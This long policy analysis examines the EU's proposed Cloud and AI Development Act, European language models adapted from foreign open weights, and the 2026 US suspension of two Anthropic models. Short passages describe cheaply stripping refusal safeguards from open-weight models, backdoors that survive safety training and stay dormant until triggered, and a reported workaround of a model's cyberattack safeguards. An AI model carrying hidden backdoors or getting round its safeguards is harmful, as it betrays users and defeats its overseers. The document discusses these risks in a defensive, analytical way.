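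Governments would have to weigh how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign state obtained them unlawfully or the service stopped. A town library's catalogue would presumably stay at level 1. Hospital records could be placed at level 2 or 3, depending on how serious a government considered an interruption to be.

The Commission reportedly expects about 70% of public workloads to need only level 1 and about 1% to need level 4, leaving roughly 29% for levels 2 and 3. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* also puts the most critical tier, including defence, at roughly 1%. These figures are forecasts, since the articles on risk assessment contain no quotas. A government could move much of its administration to level 2 by reading "public order" broadly, or read the term narrowly to keep its American contracts.

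The Commission would write the method and receive the results within three months, and it could impose a different level if it thought a government had chosen badly. That power would extend to defence and national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states, so governments may well object.

If an assessment requires a public body to move to another cloud service, the body would have at most 12 months to do so. It could avoid the requirement in exceptional cases: if no recognised service can do the job, if a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The last exception could apply widely because the proposal sets no figure for "disproportionately".

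### Why American companies can't reach the upper levels

The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) is an American law from March 2018. It ended a dispute in which Microsoft argued that an American warrant couldn't reach emails it kept in Ireland. Under the act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider can challenge it.

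Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) is wrong about level 1 and overstates the case for level 2 when it concludes that no American provider can legally meet CADA's standards. Level 1 doesn't test whether a foreign state can obtain the data. For level 2, an American company could set up a European subsidiary with its own staff and systems, and let customers hold the only encryption keys. An American order would achieve little if the parent company couldn't get at the data. However, an American court might decide that a parent that appoints the subsidiary's directors controls whatever the subsidiary holds. Auditors would have to judge this for each service, and two competent auditors could easily disagree.

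The same uncertainty underlies the dispute over "sovereignty washing", the accusation that American companies relabel ordinary cloud services as sovereign ones. The companies can point to real changes, such as European staff and separate infrastructure. The European Commission thinks these tailored versions "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign laws still apply and the service could still be cut off. Testimony from Microsoft gives this view some support. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

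But the Commission also left level 2 open to these companies. Hardly any of their products should pass the audit if the Commission is right about them. If many do pass, they will have an official EU grade for something the Commission has said they don't provide.

The text might unintentionally close level 2 to foreign-controlled providers whose home country the Commission has not approved. The list of audit evidence includes proof of this approval for any foreign-controlled provider, but the criteria require the approval only at level 3, and cite the wrong article for it. The list is only indicative, so auditors could ignore this item.

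At level 3, the provider's home country has to meet six conditions. The EU must have decided that the country's data protection is adequate. The country must have no power over the provider that conflicts with EU limits on foreign access to data, and no power to make the provider interrupt services or apply sanctions that EU or national law doesn't recognise. It must have no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. It must also keep its cloud market open to EU providers and give them equivalent access to its public contracts.

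The CLOUD Act is the obvious problem for the United States, although American lawyers could argue that its court orders include the safeguards EU law requires. Sanctions and export controls look much harder to defend. In addition, the EU's decision on American data protection covers only self-certified companies.

The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which look like better candidates. But a strict reading of the condition on sanctions could also exclude Britain, which has its own sanctions law and doesn't always follow the EU's list. Level 4 has no exception for any country, so an American-owned provider couldn't reach it even if Congress repealed the CLOUD Act.

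### Chinese or American models at level 4

The tests cover the cloud service but not the AI model. The European Commission explains in recital 10, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law, that remote access to a hosted AI system counts as a cloud service. That service includes only "the delivery and making available" of the system, not the system itself or its underlying model.

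A European-owned cloud could therefore run Chinese or American open-weight models and still reach level 4, if its other software passed. The ban on training foreign AI systems with customers' data wouldn't prevent this, because a downloaded copy sends nothing back to its developer. Auditors may ask for a document that describes the model and its training sources, so they would probably know where it came from, but none of the criteria depend on its origin.

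A DeepSeek model on a qualifying European cloud could be part of a level 4 service, while a Mistral model on Microsoft's Azure could reach level 2 at most. This makes sense if the purpose is to stop foreign governments from reading data or switching off a service, because Microsoft is subject to American orders, while DeepSeek doesn't control a copy of its model running on another company's cloud. But a defence ministry might also worry about what a Chinese developer had trained into the model, and a level 4 rating wouldn't address that. The Commission leaves supply-chain risks to a separate revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act.

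This reading isn't quite certain. Recitals don't bind as articles do, and the definitions article only refers to an older directive. Level 4 also includes a test for "software components", and someone could argue that a model is one. Weights are numbers rather than code, which favours the Commission's reading, but the program that loads and runs them is code and would have to pass the software test. Legislators could settle the question by adding a sentence to one of the articles.

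Closed models are different because the developer usually delivers the service itself. An American developer would have to meet safeguards against interruption to qualify for level 2, and could never reach level 4. Level 1 has no such requirement, so a ministry buying at that level would have no protection under CADA from an event like the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The suspension came nine days after the Commission published its package, and Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says it gave the sovereignty agenda far more prominence than any policy paper could have.

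A public body that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own server is not buying a cloud service, so none of these levels would apply to it.

### Fifteen points for European content

A model's origin does count in a different part of CADA. When public bodies buy "innovative" cloud services or AI systems, they would have to score how much each bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) says public bodies "would be encouraged" to consider this, but Article 32 makes it compulsory. Buyers would look at whether the bidder uses software, hardware or models developed in the EU, draws on EU-funded research, and strengthens Europe's security of supply. Bidders would also earn points for using European-made chips, which do not count towards the assurance levels.

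The Commission calls this "Union added value" and suggests that it carry at most 15 points out of 120. The other criteria, such as price and technical quality, would then carry 105. Suppose that a European bid earns all 15 points and a foreign bid earns none:

| | Other criteria (of 105) | Added value (of 15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bid | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stronger European bid | 88 | 15 | 103 |
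| Weaker European bid | 84 | 15 | 99 |

A European bidder can make up any gap smaller than 15 points, so the stronger European bid wins despite being 12 points behind on everything else. The weaker European bid still loses.

The points for added value can offset a large difference in price. Suppose that price carries 60 of the 105 points, the cheapest bid gets all 60, and every other bid gets 60 multiplied by the lowest price and divided by its own. If the foreign bid costs €3 million and the European one €4 million, the European bid gets 45 points for price, 15 fewer than the foreign bid, but makes up the difference with 15 points for added value. If the bids are equal in quality, the European bidder could therefore charge almost a third more and still win.

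In practice, the gaps would often be smaller, because the criterion rewards European content and foreign bidders can supply some too. If the foreign bidder in the table built its service on a Mistral model and earned 6 points instead of zero, it would finish on 106 and beat both European bids. It is unclear whether a Polish adaptation of an American model would count as "developed in the Union".

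The text also requires the criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract". In the example, it decided the award, as any scored criterion can when bids are close. The Commission presumably means that added value shouldn't outweigh large differences in price or quality. A bidder who lost by 103 to 100 would have good reason to challenge that interpretation in court.

### Too closed or too open

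Peters (2026) argued against closing the market in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, published the day the Commission released its proposal. Peters was writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. The European Parliament's research service found that reactions divided largely by where organisations come from, with support from several EU organisations and concerns about discrimination mostly from non-EU ones.

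The Commission answers the charge of fragmentation by pointing to the sovereignty schemes that individual member states already have or are preparing. A single European scheme would replace conflicting national ones, which should help any provider that sells in several countries, including American providers. The Commission answers the charge of discrimination by citing the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which lets governments restrict access to contracts where necessary to protect public order.

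That defence is reasonable for levels 2 to 4, because a public body needs them only after a risk assessment has found that public order is at stake. It is weaker for the award criterion, which is meant to build up a European industry and would also apply to contracts that have nothing to do with public order.

The opposite complaint is that CADA would change too little. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, concluded that CADA was more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build an open-source European alternative. In their view, the Commission describes reliance on foreign providers as a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information security problem. They also object to the public-order threshold, because an office can depend completely on one American supplier and still fall below it if none of its activities is important enough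 on its own.

The Commission replies that most public services don't need the highest levels and that requirements should be proportionate to the risk. Another reason for caution is that European providers, which have about 15% of the market, couldn't take over most of the public sector's computing within a 12-month migration period.

Even so, Warso and Irion's argument seems stronger. If the reported 70% is right, most public workloads could stay with the same American companies, which would only have to declare that they meet rules about location. No level 1 criterion deals directly with a foreign order to hand over data or stop the service, although the Commission claims that level 1 would reduce the risks of foreign access and disruption. Requiring an exit plan at level 1, as level 2 already does for foreign software, would cost much less than changing supplier and would make a later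 change easier.

Not all European companies want stricter rules. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, welcomes common sovereignty criteria but wants them to be "ambitious but proportionate". Its members sell cloud services, so they would gain from public demand for the upper levels. But they also run critical networks and would have to pay if the rules extended to private companies. Under the proposal, such companies may assess their cloud risks voluntarily, but the Commission could make assessments compulsory later. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the group likes the general direction of the European Parliament's draft report but is wary of compulsory requirements for private critical operators.

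*The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, from the law firm Eubelius, warns that the act would add to an already complicated set of EU procurement rules, including those in the Net Zero Industry Act. A small town with one procurement officer might decide it is safest to buy the same thing as last time.

As of November 2026, Parliament has only that draft report, which its members still have to amend and vote on. Members want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its technology companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Council asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in December 2025, before the Commission had proposed any, so governments are unlikely to reject the idea outright. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026),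 the sovereignty framework will probably be one of the main points of conflict when the two institutions negotiate. If the law took effect at the end of 2027, the first risk assessments would be due at the end of 2028, and some public bodies would still be moving their data in late 2029.

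## European models built on foreign open weights

CADA leaves unclear whether a Polish adaptation of a foreign model would earn points for European content. How much such a model makes Poland rely on the base model's developer depends on what further training can change and what happens when the base model becomes outdated.

### Who supplies the base models

The fullest count of such projects is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The first edition lists 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. It covers the whole world except the United States and China, so its totals are only a rough guide to Europe. To be listed, a project needs material government support and a stated national purpose. The funding threshold is low, at $250,000 of public money for a model project with a published budget.

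Fifty of the 139 projects are language models, and 40 of those disclose how their developers made them. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, 17 projects trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an existing one and 4 did both. The 23 projects that adapted existing models listed 36 base models in total, because several used more than one.

| Base model family | Developer | Times named | Share |
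|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (US) | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI (France) | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 | 14% |
| Whisper | OpenAI (US) | 3 | 8% |
| Other | | 1 | 3% |

Whisper transcribes speech, so it doesn't really compete with the others.

Llama's lead looks bigger when measured by project. By June 2026 the index had grown to 184 projects, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found Llama in 14 of the 25 model projects that name their base. But the count was also 14 in January, so Llama seems to have gained no new projects since then. More governments are training their own models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) says about 40% of model projects train from scratch. The index lists 21 such projects out of roughly 63, or a third, so the higher figure may include projects that both train from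 scratch and build on existing models.

Chavez names nine European model projects. Greece's Krikri uses Llama, while Poland's PLLuM, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Danish Foundation Models use Mistral at least in part. Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA, Italy's Minerva, Germany's SOOFI and the EU's OpenEuroLLM train their models from scratch. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that Europe relies on American base models less than the global totals imply. Mistral is foreign to Poland but not to the EU, so a Polish model built on it has entirely European weights, though its chips are not European.

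The index lists models built on Chinese bases in six countries, none of them in the EU. This probably understates their use in Europe. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in another Polish family, Bielik v3, are adaptations of Qwen, a Chinese model. Their developers trained them on 237 billion tokens (fragments of text) of Polish (*Bielik v3 Small*, 2025).

### Teaching Llama Greek

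*Krikri* (Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how researchers at the Athena Research Center in Athens adapted Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to Greek. Meta had trained the model on trillions of tokens, but so few were Greek that it struggled to write coherent Greek.

The first problem was the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which a language model splits text. The base model's developer chooses this list before training. Llama's list suits English, which takes 1.33 tokens per word. Greek took 2.73, so the same text in Greek needed about twice the computing and filled the model's working memory about twice as fast. The team added 20,992 tokens to the list, which cut the Greek figure to 1.65 and left the English figure unchanged. The new tokens had no learned meaning, so the team gave each one the average of the numbers representing the old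 tokens it replaced. It then trained only these new numbers, on 5 billion tokens of text, and kept the rest of the model fixed.

They then unfroze the whole model and trained it on 110 billion tokens. About 60% was Greek and 23% English, and the rest was translated texts, mathematics and computer code. They included the English and the code to limit "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. A short final run used especially high-quality texts, including questions and answers written by stronger models. The team then trained the model to follow instructions.

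The main training run took 16 Nvidia H200 chips about 50 days, or 19,200 chip-hours. Mistral's Large 4 needed nearly 300 times as many chip-hours, on faster chips. At an assumed rental price of three dollars per chip-hour, the Greek run would cost less than $60,000, excluding staff, data and failed experiments, which a university department could afford. Even so, the team thanks Amazon's cloud business and the Greek research network GRNET for help in getting the hardware.

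The adapted model averaged 59.5% on six Greek tests, up from 48.7% for the base model. Four of the tests are machine translations of English ones, so they are a somewhat imperfect measure of Greek. But the biggest gain, from 33.4% to 53.8%, came on medical questions that were not translated from English. In a separate comparison of Greek chat answers, judged by GPT-4o, the adapted model also did better than a Llama model nearly nine times its size.

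The English results were more mixed. The base version's average rose slightly, but the instruction-trained version scored lower than Meta's own chat version on competition mathematics (11.8% against 15.6%) and on a hard test of professional knowledge (25.7% against 31.1%). Better instruction-following offset these losses in the average. The losses might matter more to an engineering firm than to a hospital that wants Greek summaries.

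### Two Polish projects

Bielik 11B v3 was adapted much more extensively. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik 11B v3*, enlarged Mistral 7B v0.2 before training it further. They duplicated its 32 layers, cut seven from each copy where the two would meet, and joined the copies into a 50-layer model with 11 billion weights, which still fits on a good consumer graphics card. They then trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens in 32 languages, with Polish accounting for just over half of the documents.

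The paper doesn't give the chip-hours, but a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per weight per token puts training at about 7 × 10²² operations, some 14 times the Greek run. The base version scored 55.2 on a set of Polish tests, compared with 38.8 for the original Mistral model. Part of that gain presumably comes from the extra layers.

Ociepa and colleagues kept Mistral's vocabulary at first because they wanted to support many languages. But it handles Polish badly, using 747 tokens for the preamble to the Polish constitution and 408 for the English translation. A few months later, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization*, replaced Mistral's vocabulary with a Polish one. They set the starting values for each new token using those of similar old tokens, trained only the outermost layers on 4 billion tokens, and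 then trained the whole model on 16 billion more.

The preamble now takes 375 tokens in Polish, about half as many as before, so Polish users get roughly twice as much text for the same computing. The English version takes 631, an increase of over 50%. The chat model's overall Polish score fell from 65.9 to 64.1. Developers adapting a model can therefore change its vocabulary with less than 2% as much text as the original training used, though this reduces quality slightly and efficiency in English more.

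PLLuM, the official Polish effort, is a family of 18 models that Kocoń and colleagues made from several Llama and Mistral bases. Six research institutions built it with money from the digital ministry and trained it in Wrocław and Kraków on clusters with more than 700 Nvidia chips between them. They collected 140 billion tokens of Polish text, but only about 30 billion came from sources with suitably open licences. The models for commercial use could be trained only on this smaller collection, so copyright limited them more than computing power did.

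PLLuM's gains over its base models are less clear than Bielik's. In the Bielik team's tables, the largest PLLuM chat model scores 72.56 on a Polish test of emotional understanding, against 72.53 for Meta's chat model of the same size. The PLLuM model with 8 billion weights does slightly worse than Meta's equivalent on a test of implied meanings and trick questions. Both results come from a rival team, and neither test measures knowledge of Poland. On a 600-question test of Polish history, customs, geography and language, a PLLuM model with 12 billion weights scores 69.7%, nearly as much as a DeepSeek model more than fifty times larger. Adaptation seems to add local knowledge fairly reliably, but to improve general language ability only where the base model was weak.

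Bielik gets 71.8% on the same test, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, a general model from late 2025 with no special Polish version, gets 95.8%. Even on knowledge of Polish culture, a small national model can't count on outperforming general models, although Gemini's weights can't be downloaded.

### Adapted models and models trained from scratch

Kocoń and colleagues also trained a model from scratch, using the design of Mistral 7B with random starting weights and a new Polish vocabulary. They trained it on their full collection of about 180 billion tokens, which included other languages. The model wrote grammatical Polish but invented facts, and it did clearly worse than adapted models of the same size. They blamed the shortage of text, since developers of English-centred models train on trillions of tokens. The team then focused on adapting existing models.

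This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers, and it shows why a single mid-sized language can't easily support a base model. Training from scratch may still make sense for Europe as a whole, since a European project can draw on many languages at once.

Multilingual models still trail specialised ones on tests in a single language. On the Polish tests, Bielik's chat version scores 65.9. A preview of the 22-billion-weight EuroLLM, a European model trained from scratch, scores 55.2, and the smaller version of Apertus scores 47.3, barely ahead of the unadapted Mistral 7B at 46.0. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Bielik's developers concentrated on Polish while the EuroLLM and Apertus teams had to spread their training over dozens of languages or more.

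The results are similar in Bulgarian. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) reports that its base model scored 53.9% on a broad knowledge test, while Google's Gemma 2 of the same size scored 64.3% without any Bulgarian adaptation. EuroLLM also trailed Gemma 2 on two of the other three tests but beat it on truthfulness. It beat Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of similar size on most of the tests. BgGPT's developers therefore had good reason to build on Gemma 2. They trained it on more than 100 billion tokens of Bulgarian and English, according to Roussis and colleagues. *BgGPT 1.0* (2024) reports that the 27-billion-parameter version had the highest Bulgarian average of the open models tested, including some more than twice its size, and kept most of its English ability.

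A model trained from scratch has some advantages that test scores don't measure. EuroLLM's developers could choose all the training data and a vocabulary suited to all of their languages. With that vocabulary, the Polish preamble takes 437 tokens, close to the 404 for English. Other Europeans can also use such a model as a base. The Swiss canton of Ticino trained Apertus further to translate confidential documents, and according to CNAS, the resulting model translates them better than Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

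### What stays in the model

A team that adapts an open model controls only the data it adds. Ociepa and colleagues exclude any website that reserves its rights against data mining, and if a publisher objects later, they remove its text from future versions. But the Polish team can't apply this policy to the base model's training data, which Mistral hasn't published. Roussis and colleagues likewise note that there is little information about Llama 3.1's training data. If a court found that a base model's developer had infringed copyright, the adapting team could not remove the infringing text from the model.

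Some inherited behaviour is easy to change. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that removing such safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. An agency could presumably remove unwanted political refusals just as cheaply. Adapting a model can also weaken its safeguards by accident. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites research in which well-meaning users did this and standard tests failed to detect the change (CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*). A ministry that adapts a model therefore has to repeat the safety tests, whichever country the base model comes from.

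Backdoors are a harder problem. They are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Küsters, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, written for the German think tank cep, warns that backdoors can survive intensive safety training and stay dormant for years. The best-known experiments support the claim about safety training, but they used backdoors that researchers had planted in their own models. They show that such an attack is possible, but not that any Chinese developer has carried one out.

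It is also uncertain how well a backdoor would survive an adaptation on Bielik's scale. The Polish team trained the model on a further trillion tokens, far more text than safety training usually involves, and changed every weight. A lighter adaptation would leave more of the original model intact. In either case, the developers could not prove that the model had no backdoor, and this would also be true if the base model came from California.

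Foreign influence can also enter through training data written by foreign models. Ociepa and colleagues used DeepSeek's V3 model to write some of the answers used to train Bielik to respond well. The Greek team used Google's Gemma in a similar way. Developers who train models from scratch can do this too, so knowing a model's base isn't enough to identify every foreign model that contributed to it.

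### Licences and the next release

Once a model is on a European server, it depends little on the developer of its base model, who can't switch it off. But the base model's licence still applies. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* finds that adapted models generally keep the licence of their base, and Roussis and colleagues had to release Krikri under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. The Apache 2.0 licence, which the Bielik team uses for its Polish-vocabulary models, is far safer for users because it is irrevocable for anyone who respects its terms.

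Llama is the most popular family of base models, but the German IT consultancy INNOQ points out in *The Sovereignty Trap* that Meta's licence for Llama 4 explicitly excludes users in the EU. No government ordered the exclusion, but INNOQ says Meta gives European regulation as the reason. The Greek team can keep using Llama 3.1, but by INNOQ's account of the licence, it couldn't lawfully base a new version of Krikri on Llama 4.

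New open releases could also stop. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the company's newer model, Muse Spark, "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form after an internal safety review. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* also reports signs of a more closed approach at Alibaba. Together, Meta and Alibaba supplied more than half of the 36 named bases.

So far, teams adapting open models have changed suppliers without much trouble. The Greek researchers built their first model on Mistral 7B, then moved to Llama for Krikri, which scored 11.6 points higher in Greek. BgGPT's developers moved from Mistral to Gemma, and Kocoń and colleagues tried ten base models from different developers. The text collections and most of the methods, which are the expensive parts for a small team, carry over to a new base model. Teams also have another American option since OpenAI published open weights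 under Apache 2.0, and Mistral now offers Large 4.

The danger is that several suppliers stop releasing open weights at around the same time, perhaps because they all conclude that publishing their best models has become unsafe or unprofitable. Adapters would then have to keep using the last good open base. Bielik suggests how far they could fall behind. Its Mistral base was about two years old when version 3 came out. Despite its Polish adaptation, the base version of Bielik scored 55.2 on the Polish tests, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, which is somewhat larger and had no Polish adaptation, scored 62.7. A team that never has to train a base model also doesn't learn how, and it would badly need that skill if open releases stopped.

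### The dispute over Chinese weights

Qwen's score shows why Chinese models are tempting. In Global Times' *Europe’s AI ‘awakening moment’* (2026), Yao Xu and Huang Kaiyue of Fudan University in Shanghai call open weights the cheapest sovereignty tool available and note that most come from China. They consider a downloaded model more sovereign than an American one rented over the internet, because it runs on European hardware under European law and nobody abroad can revoke it. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in this conclusion, but The Economist has made a similar argument, presenting Chinese models as insurance in case the United States cuts Europe off.

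They are right about control of the copy, as CADA's treatment of models implies, but they overstate two other points. European engineers can test a downloaded model, but they can't inspect it as they would source code, because nobody knows how to read most of what the weights encode. The weights are also not cheap to run. The main example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as Large 4.

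Küsters objects mainly on security grounds. He raises the risk of backdoors and cites findings that DeepSeek's model censors politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases and repeats Chinese propaganda more than ChatGPT does, even on lifestyle and culture. Further training can fix a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, but a slight slant across many answers about food or travel is much harder to find. Such bias would be a serious flaw in a school tutor but almost irrelevant in a program that sorts invoices. A backdoor could do far more damage in a model allowed to write code or run equipment than in one that only summarises letters.

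Küsters also argues that Europe doesn't need Chinese models, since Mistral's are good enough for most industrial purposes and small specialised models often beat large general ones. The second point only weakly supports this, because a German manufacturer could also specialise a small Qwen model, and on the Polish evidence it might do better with one. CFG is less optimistic about Mistral, estimating that its models lag 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones and cost more per token. CFG made that estimate before Mistral released Large 4, which is much closer to the Chinese open-weight models.

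CFG argues that uncritical adoption of Chinese models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". This is true of future versions, but much less so of a model already in use. CFG wants public buyers to favour European open-weight developers in areas such as cybersecurity and public services, without making openness compulsory where closed models are clearly better. It doesn't propose banning Chinese models, and it warns against relying on Mistral alone.

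The US House committees go further in their report of 20 November 2026, which compares Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download, adapt and rename them. The Bielik models built on Qwen show that this can happen, although their developers didn't hide the origin. The committees warned that removing Chinese models could again take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

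The committees' own evidence suggests that the comparison is exaggerated. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told them it could take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could easily switch away from most of the others. Six months is a substantial delay, but the work doesn't involve replacing equipment on masts. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything.

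The report is more convincing on supply. Free models may not stay free, because Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while the state supports them with investment and subsidised computing, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The two Republican chairmen want American developers to offer a better alternative, which would give Europeans another supplier but wouldn't make them independent.

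China's government had already drafted rules that could directly affect the supply. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, so the controls wouldn't affect European copies of Qwen and DeepSeek models. New models wouldn't be exempt before their release. Open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure, but officials could still refuse them.

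The draft also leaves access through websites, apps and APIs uncontrolled. If it takes effect as written, Europeans could use China's best models through these services without restriction, though this gives them the least control, while downloading the next one might require a licence from Beijing. Until the final list is in force, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and it has good reason to allow this, because Chinese companies have gained many users abroad through open models.

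The EU's open source strategy doesn't settle whether Europeans should build on these models. The European Commission wants to promote open European alternatives at every layer of technology, and estimates that the strategy will need €2 billion of public and private money over seven years. That is less than €300 million a year for all open-source software, including AI models. The Commission defines open source by licence, so a Chinese model under Apache 2.0 qualifies but Krikri doesn't, because Meta's licence restricts some users. The Commission also plans a framework for recognising open-source solutions that comply with EU rules and fit EU values. Whoever writes the criteria will have to decide whether a Qwen model with a year of Polish training can pass.

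## The argument that access to foreign models can be cut off

A team with a downloaded copy can go on using a foreign model whatever its developer does. Most European organisations have no such copy, because they rent American models over the internet. This is the starting point of the best-known argument for European models, which has five premises:

- Europe relies on foreign models.
- A foreign government or company can withdraw them.
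- Losing them would be costly.
- European models would reduce the loss.
- Nothing cheaper would reduce it as well.

Few people dispute that Europe relies on American models, but it can depend heavily on them as a group without depending much on any one. That distinction mattered in June 2026, when the US government forced two of the models off the market.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

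Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. That Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

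The government was concerned that someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, a problem researchers at Amazon had reported. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several older and weaker models, including a competitor's, could produce the same results. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. According to the same press accounts, Anthropic had about ninety minutes to comply.

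Commerce used an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence for particular items. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

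Both grounds look stretched. The second concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Danes as much as to Russians. The letter also treated access to a model through an API as an export, although Commerce had said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce this power, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, raising these objections. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose to negotiate, and calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. A court might well find that Commerce exceeded its authority, but a European company that loses a service would need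 a replacement before the court ruled.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access to the model for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after they had lost access.

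Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. It also promised American agencies earlier access to new models, so the US government ended the dispute with more influence over Anthropic's releases than before.

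OpenAI had a milder experience with GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the model to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The public release was set for 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

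A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI had never needed permission. This is formally correct, since an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing of new models. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening, so refusing would have been risky.

### Whether Europe was the target

European politicians called the order a "kill switch", meaning a foreign government's ability to disable a service that others depend on. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had already used the phrase in early June, when the Commission presented its sovereignty package. She said one aim was that nobody should have a kill switch over Europe's critical systems.

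French politicians from the far right to the far left responded to the cut-off. Christakis reports that Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that others can switch off, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the cut-off as a step towards making such measures normal and called for European research on frontier models. PYMNTS reports that the Socialist group in the European Parliament wanted CADA to make private operators of critical services assess their dependence on foreign clouds.

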